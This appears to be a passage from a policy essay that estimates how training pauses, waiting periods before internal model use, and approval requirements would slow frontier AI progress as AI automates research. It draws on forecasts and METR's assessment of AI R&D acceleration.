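As a rough check on the value of computing power, Larsen and Dean estimate that limiting capability research to 15% of each lab's chips from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by about a year. That cut, from 64% to 15%, is a loss of 2.1 doublings. If each doubling saves as much time as each halving loses, tripling a lab's chips would save about nine months, compared with six and a half in the example. Larsen and Dean say they are not very confident in the details of their proposal, but both figures suggest that pooling would save months rather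 than years.

### Which delays hold up the whole project

A 25% slowdown in one office need not slow a whole project by 25%. The effect depends on whether the delay falls on what project managers call the critical path, the chain of steps that sets the finishing date. Suppose a project needs 12 months to build a data centre, nine to work out its training method and three to hire engineers. It does all of these at once, then trains a model for three months, so it finishes after 15 months. Two extra months of hiring would not change the finishing date, but two extra months of building the data centre would push it back to 17 months.

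Anthropic recently delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports a projection from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that this will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is so small because Anthropic's researchers keep running experiments in the meantime, with help from its existing models.

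A shorter delay can slow progress much more if it is repeated. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. The AI Futures Project forecasts that if a lab did this throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's forecasting model to estimate that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 37 days, and that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days.

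Each day of these repeated waits therefore sets progress back by more than two days, because every new model helps to develop the next one. In the projection for the late training run, each day of waiting sets progress back by about an hour and a half. These forecasts are uncertain and all come from one model of how AI research will speed up. Lifland also favours a pause in AI development and argues that Anthropic's measures are too weak, so low estimates of the delay support his case. The difference between a single delay and a repeated one is more reliable than the exact number of days.

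A slow security clearance might therefore barely delay a national project if the recruit's future colleagues could carry on without them. A five-month delay in ordering chips could set the project back five months if it was short of chips. Requiring officials to approve every internal use of a new model could cause a longer delay than either, since it would hold up researchers each time their tools improved. Anthropic's chief executive wants a waiting period of 60 to 90 days to become law for all frontier companies. Private labs would then have to wait too, so the same rule would not put a national project at a disadvantage.

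### Approvals when AI does the research

Waiting for minor approvals will probably hold back progress more as AI takes over research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks, examined how much AI was already speeding up the company's work. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast over the past year as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

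Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, calculated what the finding implies for researchers. Progress comes from both better methods and more computing power, so for overall progress to double without faster growth in computing power, methods must improve two to three times as fast. Researchers' work is only one of two inputs to better methods, so in her model it must speed up by the square of that factor, or about four to nine times. After allowing for discoveries getting harder, she guesses tenfold, which she compares to each researcher living through ten days for every day outside. Anthropic's staff have informally put the figure at about twelvefold.

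If every leading lab moved at twice the pace in the break-even example, pooling would be worth only a little over three months of progress. But the same change could also make tripling the chips more valuable than the example allows, once AI can suggest and write far more experiments than a lab has chips to run. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) notes that progress has roughly doubled without a shortage of computing power holding it back, but thinks one could later.

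Approvals take up a larger share of the total time as the work between them gets faster. If a team must wait two days for approval before each experiment, and each experiment depends on the result of the last, running the experiments faster does not shorten the waits.

| Time per experiment | Experiments in 60 days without approvals | With a two-day approval each time | Output lost |
|---|---|---|---|
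| 10 days | 6 | 5 | 17% |
| 5 days | 12 | 8.6 | 29% |
| 2 days | 30 | 15 | 50% |
| 1 day | 60 | 20 | 67% |

The approval takes two days in every row, so officials might think nothing had changed. To keep the loss at 17% when experiments take two days, they would have to approve each one in less than ten hours. If the approvals slowed the search for better methods but not the purchase of chips, the break-even point in the example would fall from six years to two years as experiments shortened from ten days to two days.

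A team with several independent ideas could avoid some of the loss by working on one while it waited to test another. This helps less when each result decides the next step. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* summarises a July 2026 report which argues that even millions of automated researchers may be limited by how well a developer can divide their work and recombine the results. If so, much of AI research will remain sequential, and adding researchers won't make up for the time spent waiting between steps.

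AI could also do the reviewing, and probably would for routine experiments at a private lab. A government might find this harder to accept, because Congress would expect a named official to answer for each decision. But if each team had its own allowance of chips, only large training runs would need approval. A two-week review before each 100-day run would reduce the number of runs by about 12%, and it would slow research by less than that if researchers ran smaller experiments while they waited.
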